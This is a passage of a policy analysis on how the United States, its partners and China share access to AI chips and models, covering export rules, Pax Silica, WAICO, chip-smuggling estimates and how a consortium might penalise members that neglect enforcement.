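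The chip ban would also be almost impossible to apply to the supplier countries. If American regulators neglected their duties, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off a country whose military protection they rely on. Members could more easily bar imports from the United States, since even a country that makes no chips can refuse to buy American AI products. But they would then lose access to the largest source of frontier AI, and many might prefer to leave the agreement.

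## How the United States, its partners and China share access in practice

In January 2025, the United States published a rule that would have tied access to advanced chips to security duties, much as Belfield proposes. It planned to ration chips for most of the world and offer larger rations to governments that helped to guard them, but dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Since then, the United States has negotiated with governments and companies one at a time, and has formed a partnership of about two dozen countries with few firm obligations. China has founded an organisation that also requires little of its members.

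### Three tiers of chip buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the AI Diffusion Framework a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Exemptions and caps divided countries into three tiers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

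| Tier | Countries | Chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia | No cap |
| Middle tier | About 120 | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | None |

The cap was set by performance and was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A country that used its whole quota to train one model, at 40 percent of capacity, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS used the same number of operations in the rule's new control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Smaller buyers, such as universities, could import up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. A cluster of that size would need more than four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations.

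Under the rule, a middle-tier government could double its cap from about 50,000 chips to about 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington that required it to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with American policy. Belfield's plan for a chip agreement doesn't specify how many more chips a government would gain by taking on enforcement duties.

Companies could also seek more access themselves. A cloud company based in an allied country could apply for a general approval to place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, as long as at least 75 percent stayed in allied countries. A company with a million chips could put 70,000 in India and another 70,000 in Brazil, but no more than 250,000 in total outside the allied countries. A company based in the middle tier could apply to buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years.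 Applicants had to meet security standards, report on their chips and accept inspections by American officials.

A country that met these conditions got a larger quota but did not join the 18 allies. The allies did not have to make any new commitments, and one that grew careless about smuggling would keep its exemption until BIS changed the list.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier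 status.

Companies had lobbied hard against the rule, so the diplomatic argument may not have been decisive, but the problem it described was real. The middle tier included Israel, Singapore and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal. A ranking by country offends governments below the top tier, including those that have done nothing wrong. Because the rule never took full effect, nobody learned whether a government would have tightened its customs checks in exchange for 50,000 more chips.

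### Separate deals with governments and companies

The Gulf states gained access to advanced American chips without the rule. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security regulations with American ones and to keep American technology from leaking. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

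These deals show fairly clearly which access was given in return for which duty. The buyers got chips because they agreed to guard them and report on them, and the department could refuse the next licence if they failed. But each deal has its own terms, so a third country cannot tell from them what it would have to do to get the same treatment. The Gulf states also had a lot of money to invest in the United States, which most countries cannot offer however well they police their ports.

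The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025, is closer to export promotion. Groups of American companies propose a complete package for a particular country or region, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. If the government selects a package, it can support the sale with loans, guarantees, insurance or technical help. The companies must obey American export controls. The order places no requirements on the customer's government. However, a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on one package will find it expensive to change suppliers, which gives Washington some influence later.

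The United States has also given access to China, which made no promises about safety or enforcement. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, an older but still powerful model, to approved customers in China on condition that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue. Four days later his administration launched a partnership to reduce friendly countries' dependence on China.

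### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The State Department calls that partnership Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs it, and it covers the supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. Representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the UAE and Australia attended the launch, with guests from Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The National reported that the UAE formally joined at the beginning of 2026. India joined in February.

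Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That brought the total to about two dozen. The same week, nearly three dozen governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The governments closest to Washington thus promised to regulate their developers lightly, whereas in Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans a country earns access partly by regulating its developers.

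Members would face little penalty for breaking the promise. Gulf Daily News describes Pax Silica as non-binding, and The Jerusalem Post calls agreement to the AI Opportunity Statement symbolic. The Jerusalem Post also reports that Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. That may be valuable to a country that needs to finance a mine or chip factory, but it does not guarantee members a quota of chips or access to a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment noted that some observers in India saw the group as a "club" whose members could control choke points in the chip supply chain; such a club would need rules about what each member withholds and from whom.

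The United States and nine partners took a small step in that direction on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Tulsa Today published the full text. Five of the partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier of the 2025 rule.

The declaration mostly defines terms. It defines "sensitive technologies" as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile party a meaningful advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, terminals, communications, energy and logistics networks. The signatories affirm that protecting both is a shared endeavour. The text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and a footnote explains that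 some participants take this to mean artificial intelligence.

None of this binds a government to any specific action. The declaration has no list of controlled chips, no deadline, no inspectors and no penalty. On enforcement, the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on their "respective policies", which leaves each of them with its own export laws. A signatory that let restricted chips through its port would therefore break no specific rule in the declaration. On access, they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration does not entitle a signatory to any chips, even if it stops all smuggling.

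Any firmer duties would have to come from the working groups. The State Department proposes five:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The group on harbours and hubs looks the most relevant to smuggling, particularly since Singapore and the UAE have two of the world's busiest transit ports. It could agree on which chips to track and let customs services compare records. The definitions would help, because governments cannot jointly protect a technology until they agree on what it is. But officials could also meet for years without producing a binding rule.

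### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for citizens of allied countries, including Pax Silica members. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so such an order can apply to a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris. Few online providers know their customers' nationality, which helps explain why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

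The AI Diffusion Framework would have been less restrictive. It controlled copies of model weights but not use of a model over an API, and it exempted 18 allies, including the other six members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). In June 2026, citizens of those six countries lost access to the two models on the same day as everyone else.

The G7's leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the order and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". For a country such as France or Canada, the value of that status would depend on whether the scheme restrained the United States as well as the partner. The scheme could, for example, require the United States to give notice before a suspension, explain the danger in confidence, and exempt users in countries that met agreed security standards. The status would be worth little if the Commerce Department could still act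 overnight against all foreigners.

The United States was recruiting members for Pax Silica during the same suspension. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that officials announced the expansion at the US Institute of Peace. The ten new members joined an American AI partnership in a week when none of their citizens could use the newest model from one of America's leading AI companies, and signing did not restore their access.

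The order treated access as a matter between the US government and an American company, and the suspension ended after about 18 days because Anthropic accepted duties. No foreign government had to do anything. Under many of the proposals, a member could keep its access by opening a data centre or tightening its export controls, but neither step would have prevented this suspension.

There is a case for suspending access without first checking every partner's record, because officials who believe a model has a dangerous flaw may have only hours to respond. A consortium would therefore need its own emergency power. But an emergency suspension should also cover domestic users if the flaw is equally dangerous in their hands, and the June order, as written, applied only to foreigners. A treaty could require any emergency suspension to treat all members' citizens alike and to expire after a fixed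 time unless the members renewed it.

### British testing

Britain soon had a similar problem with early testing, its strongest form of access. In September 2026 the US government asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly withdrew the request in October.

Britain belonged to the top tier of the 2025 rule, shares intelligence with the United States, and was a founding partner of Pax Silica. It had not broken an agreement, leaked a model or failed an inspection before the reported reversal, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration the following month.

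The request was also a strange use of leverage, because testing benefits the supplier too, and an American review that came first would leave the institute less time to find flaws. Washington may have had a reasonable motive, since a government might want to know what a model can do before even a friendly foreign agency does. That would justify an agreed order of testing with a time limit, perhaps two weeks for each side. Without such an agreement, Britain's access depends on what the US government asks of the companies at any given time.

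### The appeal of Chinese models

Two weeks after the June order, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported complaints from experts that improvised American decisions about access were undermining Washington's effort to sell AI abroad. Chinese models can benefit from this without being the best, as long as they are useful and available.

It is less clear whether many users switched to Chinese models during the 18 days. The most direct evidence would be daily traffic on services that pass requests to many companies' models, along with downloads of open weights. Both measures can mislead. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own machines may generate one download and no visible traffic after that, while a thousand downloads may come from people who try a model once. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the order from that of any new model released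 in the same weeks.

A rush to Chinese models would have been somewhat surprising anyway. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch in an afternoon to an older Anthropic model or to one from OpenAI or Google, whereas large organisations take months to approve a new supplier. The order was more likely to influence the next contract, when a government or company decided how much work to entrust to a model that Washington could switch off. Those decisions would not appear in the June figures.

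### What China's organisation offers

China wants to benefit from these worries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August China counted 38 founding members, none of them G7 or EU countries.

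Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no entry requirements, according to an analysis by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). The members' Council approves applications. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI with others that can supply it, help members train people, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development.

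Matching buyers with sellers does not in itself give members access. If a country told WAICO that it needed a medical model and 500 chips to run it, WAICO could introduce it to a Chinese supplier, but the country would still have to agree on a price. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. His request suggests that membership does not already provide such access.

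China has made more concrete promises outside the agreement. In *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intelligent Majority"), the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for developing countries, centres for applying AI, and MAZU, a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China made these offers to developing countries in general, so they do not obviously depend on membership. Access to Chinese companies' open-weight models does not obviously depend on it either, since anyone can download them.

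In return, members owe an annual contribution. The Council will set it using the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes and may consider a country's wealth. Neither Magliveras nor Sytnik mentions a limit on training, a right of inspection or a duty to control exports. WAICO would spread benefits without the safeguards described in proposals for an international AI agency, although one of its stated purposes is to promote safe and trustworthy AI.

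Because members have so few duties, it matters less whether they can lose their rights. In going through the agreement's main articles, Magliveras describes how a state can leave, with at least a year's notice and its debts paid, but no procedure for suspending or expelling one. Sytnik adds that members must settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. If the agreement has no suspension clause, the general law of treaties would still let the other members suspend it towards a state that had seriously breached it, but only if they all agreed, so one member friendly to that state could block the suspension.

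Each member of the Council has one vote, so China formally has no more power there than Laos. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. The last column of the table assumes that the smallest permitted number attend and that none abstain.

| Members | Smallest number that must attend | Votes needed |
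|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the votes needed at one for three members and 13 for 29, apparently by rounding the fractions down. The first row is included because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and China's foreign ministry said the country was the first to do so. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The same article reports that the agreement itself took effect that day, which could be right only if a third country had also ratified in time.

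WAICO's members have equal votes, but some may have more influence than others. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China's government keeps the official copy of the treaty. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. Sytnik points out that no rule limits the share of funding that one donor may provide, requires a public register of donations or deals with conflicts of interest. A country that paid for most of the training courses would have a large say in what they taught, including whose technical standards the students learned, even if the agreement gave it no such power.

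China may not be a more dependable supplier than the United States. The Jerusalem Post reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Countries could keep any weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next version.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It was thought to be the only country in both, according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. A draft that the government released for public comment gives sharing good practice, building skills and narrowing the technology gap as reasons for joining WAICO, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

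In January, Helberg said he did not want a "purity test" for partners that worked with China, because a strict one would leave the United States with few friends, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August the State Department had drafted a much harsher letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Membership of Pax Silica could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones, according to Outlook Business' *China or US*.

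Reuters, which saw the draft, could not determine whether or when the department would send it. If the draft became policy, members would have to promise not to join a rival group, a duty that the shared-access proposals generally lack. Such a promise has little to do with protecting technology. A member that stayed out of WAICO could remain in Pax Silica even if it let thousands of restricted chips be smuggled across its border. A member could also lose its place for sending officials to a training course in Shanghai, even if it searched every container for chips.

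A rule against double membership would be easier to check than a duty to police smugglers, because anyone can see who has signed a treaty. It would also make it harder for a state to turn to an outside supplier whenever one side asked something of it. But it would force countries that Washington would rather keep to choose a side. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica since the start, was considering an invitation to join WAICO, according to Sytnik, two months before it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

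Kazakhstan did not sign that declaration, but neither did more than half of Pax Silica's members, so its absence is not evidence that it was punished. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would also hurt the United States, which recruited it largely for its critical minerals. China has a near-monopoly on several of those minerals and has already restricted supplies during its tariff dispute with Trump.

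## What happens to a member that takes the benefits and shirks the duties

In its draft letter, the State Department threatened partners that joined a rival group, but not partners that neglected their customs checks. The table compares the main arrangements by what a state could lose and which failures could lead to that loss.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Duties that are conditions | Who finds a breach | Stated penalty | Gap |
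|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Money | None for states | A court, if a firm does not pay | Legal claim on the firm | Ignores what governments do |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Frontier systems | Possibly joining a safety regime | Those who admit members | Refusal of entry | No rule for later neglect |
| CERN | Votes, posts, contracts | Dues, other treaty obligations | The Council | Loss of vote; expulsion | Results are public |
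| European "CERN for AI" | Models, research, income | Secrecy, cybersecurity | Not specified | Loss of votes, then access, then membership | National AI projects |
| MAGIC | Discoveries, profits | None; chip supply depends on the ban | Other members | Loss of chips | Discoveries and profits continue |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Computing quota | Supervised work only, inspection | Members, by vote | Graded loss of access; off-switch | Lax export controls |
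| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Right to own AI chips | Training limits, monitoring | A council | Sanctions, UN referral | US and Chinese vetoes at the UN |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | A safer world | None | AI safety institutes | Order to pause | Nothing to withdraw |
| Intelsat for AGI | Profits, API access, trade | Training limit, no aggression | Two-thirds of votes | Loss of good standing | No enforcement duty |
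| Allied Public-Private Partnership | Frontier model | Possibly export controls | The United States, in effect | Access can end | No hearing |
| IAEA | Aid, reserve fuel | Safeguards | Board of Governors | Loss of aid; suspension | Export controls |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Standards, tracking, export controls | Auditors | No further chips | Delivered chips |
| Certification, strong version | Chips, markets | Regulation, trade bars | Certifying body | Automatic trade bars | Military AI |
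| Chips for Peace | Shared models, chips | Regulation, sharing, export controls | The coalition | Loss of benefits, if tied to all three | How closely to tie them |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Larger chip quota | Security, export controls | US Commerce Department | Never tested | Top-tier allies owed nothing new |
| Gulf chip deals | Chips | Security, reporting | US Commerce Department | Refusal of the next licence | Terms vary by buyer |
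| Pax Silica | Investment opportunities | None binding | Nobody | None | No right to chips or models |
| WAICO | Training, introductions to suppliers | Annual dues | Nobody named | None known | No safety or export duties |

Few of these arrangements make a benefit depend on action against smugglers. In those that do, a member that fails to act usually loses the next delivery but keeps everything it has already received.

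### When it pays to comply

A simple test helps to show when the threat of losing access would be enough. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the proposals. A member that cares only about its own gains complies when

c < p × q × r × V

The letters stand for:

- *c*, what the member saves by neglecting the duty
- *p*, the chance that someone detects the neglect
- *q*, the chance that the other members then agree to punish it
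- *r*, the share of the benefit that they can withdraw
- *V*, what future access is worth to the member

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.4, *r* is 0.6, *V* is 10 and *c* is 1. The expected loss from shirking is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2. This is more than the 1 that the member would save, so it complies. If an outside supplier then offers something nearly as good, and the value of the consortium's access (*V*) falls to 6, the expected loss falls to 0.72 and the member shirks. With the other values unchanged, the member shirks once *V* drops below about 8.3.

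Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for another. If inspectors caught every offender (*p* = 1) but members punished only one in ten, the expected loss in the first example would be 0.6, half of what it was with mediocre inspectors and members more willing to punish.

The test leaves out reasons to behave well other than access, such as fear of dangerous AI, concern for reputation, or the risk of wider sanctions. It also treats a government as a single calculating actor, but a customs officer who takes bribes may shirk even when the country as a whole would lose.

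### Detecting a training run and detecting neglect

A forbidden training run is the easier breach to find. Belfield expects oversight of frontier training to concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list.

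One technique he describes would check for unreported runs without revealing a company's secrets. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The method works only on chips the auditor knows about, so a member that lets chips go missing also makes hidden training runs elsewhere harder to detect.

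Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first collected allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle and added an allowance for buyers who avoid that market, which gave about 700,000.

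Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's count of sellers also draws on CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The original range was also very wide, at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

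A consortium cannot determine *p* from any of these figures. Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to estimate the total. It chose about 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80, partly because investigators detect roughly a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. If 25 percent also held for governments, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the member would shirk.

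The true chance of catching a negligent government is probably lower than the chance of catching a smuggler. Most known cases involve companies, and the largest remain unproven:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's own checks located only about 86,000. Megaspeed says that it obeys American export controls.
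- Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty with its founder in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. The 1,776 Hao Global chips that Epoch counts as having reached China account for less than 1 percent of it. A tribunal that required proof to a criminal standard would so far have very little evidence to act on.

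Malaysia's case shows how hard it is to establish that a government is at fault when chips go missing. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 the country's trade minister said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia formed a task force and later adopted its own export controls. Its customs officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, with false descriptions on the paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the network involved to at least five cases worth more than $25 million.

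Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The seizures amount to less than 1 percent of that gap. The comparison is rough because the seizures came later and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit. Malaysia could still cite the seizures as proof of effort, even if a critic cited the gap as proof of neglect.

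Smugglers can also switch to routes through other countries. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia processors through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some shipments went from Taiwan to Hong Kong through Vietnam, where chip-testing plants made the stop plausible. C4ADS (2026) thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips named in documents.

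Forbidden users can also use chips remotely, without moving them across a border. Epoch AI's estimate excludes Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch published it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies, among others, with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of capacity, a cluster of that size would need about 39 days to reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

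Exporters must now obtain evidence that a foreign data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre will not provide it, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A consortium could adopt the same presumption for governments. A member that refused to open its customs records would then count as negligent, without proof of what its officials intended.

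### Agreeing on a penalty

Once inspectors have reported a breach, *q* depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose that nine members judge a tenth, and that each has a 70 percent chance of voting to punish the accused if it is guilty and a 10 percent chance if it is innocent. If they decide independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Votes needed | Chance of punishing a guilty member | Chance of punishing an innocent one |
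|---|---|---|
| Three of nine | Over 99% | 5% |
| Five of nine | 90% | 0.1% |
| Six of nine | 73% | Under 0.01% |
| Six of nine, including one member with a veto | 56% | Under 0.01% |
| All nine | 4% | Practically zero |

The first rule is close to the Multi-Sovereign strategy's off-switch, which 30 percent of members could trigger. The IAEA's Board decides by something like the second rule, and CERN's Council by something like the third. Intelsat for AGI resembles the fourth, because the United States holds a large enough share to block any major decision. WAICO may have to rely on the last, if general treaty law is its only means of suspending a member.

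A majority of five looks best in this example, but countries seldom vote independently. Allies of the accused tend to vote together, and a state that expects to be accused next year has reason to be lenient. The figures for vetoes are therefore probably too optimistic when the accused has a powerful ally, and nearly useless when the accused holds the veto.

A powerful country may not even face a formal accusation. Wasil notes that in 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but the organisation opened no official investigation. A consortium could reduce this problem by letting its inspectors start a case without the members' permission.

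Delay also weakens a penalty. If *V* = 10 means ten years of access worth 1 a year, then after a two-year decision only 8 is left to withdraw. The expected loss in the first example then falls to 0.96, and the member gains by shirking. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and restricted it in November 2026, even though they needed no foreign government's vote.

### What a consortium can take back

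The benefits of membership differ greatly in *r*. This ranking runs from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Benefit | What the supplier can stop | What the member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API access | All further use, within minutes | Past answers and anything built from them |
| Money | Payments not yet made | Payments already received |
| Chips | Further deliveries and rented capacity | Chips already delivered |
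| Model weights | Updates and newer versions | A working copy |
| Published science | Nothing | Everything |

A member cut off from the API loses nearly all the future value of that access, a larger share than with any other benefit. But this can make the other members slower to use the penalty. If a country's hospitals depend on the model, switching it off may endanger patients. Governments that would readily delay a shipment of chips may therefore refuse to cut off API access. A consortium could keep medical and emergency services running and suspend the rest.

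For money, *r* depends on the payment schedule. A fund that pays a member's whole share each January has nothing to withhold until the next January, while monthly payments would leave something to withhold throughout the year.

A chip embargo puts real pressure on a member that shirks its duties, but the pressure builds slowly. If chips last four years and a member replaces a quarter of them each year, an embargo leaves it with three quarters of its original stock after one year and half after two. A government that wanted its chips for a single dangerous project might finish before the shortage mattered.

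The American rule of November 2026 extends legal control to chips that suppliers have already shipped. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it begins to use these chips for Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule gives Washington grounds to punish the owner but no way to shut down the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports, so the threat still depends on their needing more chips.

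The same rule also removed the American licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government had never enforced that requirement. A consortium that shared weights would need its own controls on copying, and they would have to be working before it delivered the weights.

### What future access is worth

An outside supplier lowers *V* even if its product is inferior, because a member that is cut off loses only the difference in value between the consortium's access and that product. Chinese models and WAICO's introductions to suppliers already give some countries such an alternative.

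An excluded member could also buy chips from smugglers. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A member that needed $1 billion of chips, and could find that many, would therefore pay an extra $500 million to $1 billion. It would lose that money, the warranty and technical support, but not the full value of having the chips.

A member that ignores chip smugglers also weakens the deterrent against misbehaviour by every other member, because it helps sustain a market that supplies countries the consortium has already punished. A few thousand smuggled chips make little difference, but a grey market that handles hundreds of thousands could enable several medium-sized countries to withstand an embargo.

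### Why members may not want to punish

Stopping chip sales to an offender is itself an enforcement duty, and members can neglect it as easily as customs checks. The country that makes the chips loses the sales, while every member benefits from deterring future cheating. That country will be tempted to delay by asking for more evidence and then for a review of it.

The US government reportedly had a similar problem with enforcement in 2026. In May, in August and again on 5 November, President Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and one of his under secretaries resisted. Axios reported this, citing unnamed officials, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with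 China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay.

The public record fits the claim that enforcement had slowed. By mid-November the Commerce Department had not added anyone to its Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, since October 2025. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* called this the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

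The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November. The decision followed two weeks of press coverage of Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed and public complaints from senators and the Treasury Secretary, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Domestic embarrassment may have influenced the decision more than the evidence did, since the investigation was already two years old. An international consortium could not count on a similar scandal to prompt action, least of all in the country whose exports it wanted to stop.

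Even then, experts disagreed about whether the US blacklisting would hurt Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official in the Biden administration, argued that it would have essentially no effect on the company's ability to buy Nvidia processors, because the listing left out a designation that covers foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse licences for the company by default. The reply seems right for the most advanced chips, but McGuire's objection still partly holds for weaker ones. Members of a consortium could use similar ambiguities to appear tough at little cost to their own exporters.

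Punishing a government is riskier than punishing a company, because a government may respond with tariffs, withhold minerals or close a military base. It may also join a rival group, and the consortium would then lose access to its ports and customs records. These risks grow with the size of the offender's market, so small countries are likely to receive most of the penalties. That would be unfair, and it would also fail to stop the largest leaks, because the busiest trading hubs are the riskiest to punish.

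Still, the United States has now threatened governments as well as companies. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department is to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. This is close to the enforcement condition that "Intelsat for AGI" lacks, but it comes from one government, which can still overlook evasion tolerated by a country it needs.

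### Making the threat believable

*Graded penalties* can deter more than a single harsh penalty, because members are more willing to impose them. If halving the severity of a penalty lowered *r* from 0.6 to 0.3 but raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.9, the expected loss in the first example would rise from 1.2 to 1.35. The Multi-Sovereign strategy and the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory both have graded penalties, but neither lists careless customs enforcement as an offence.

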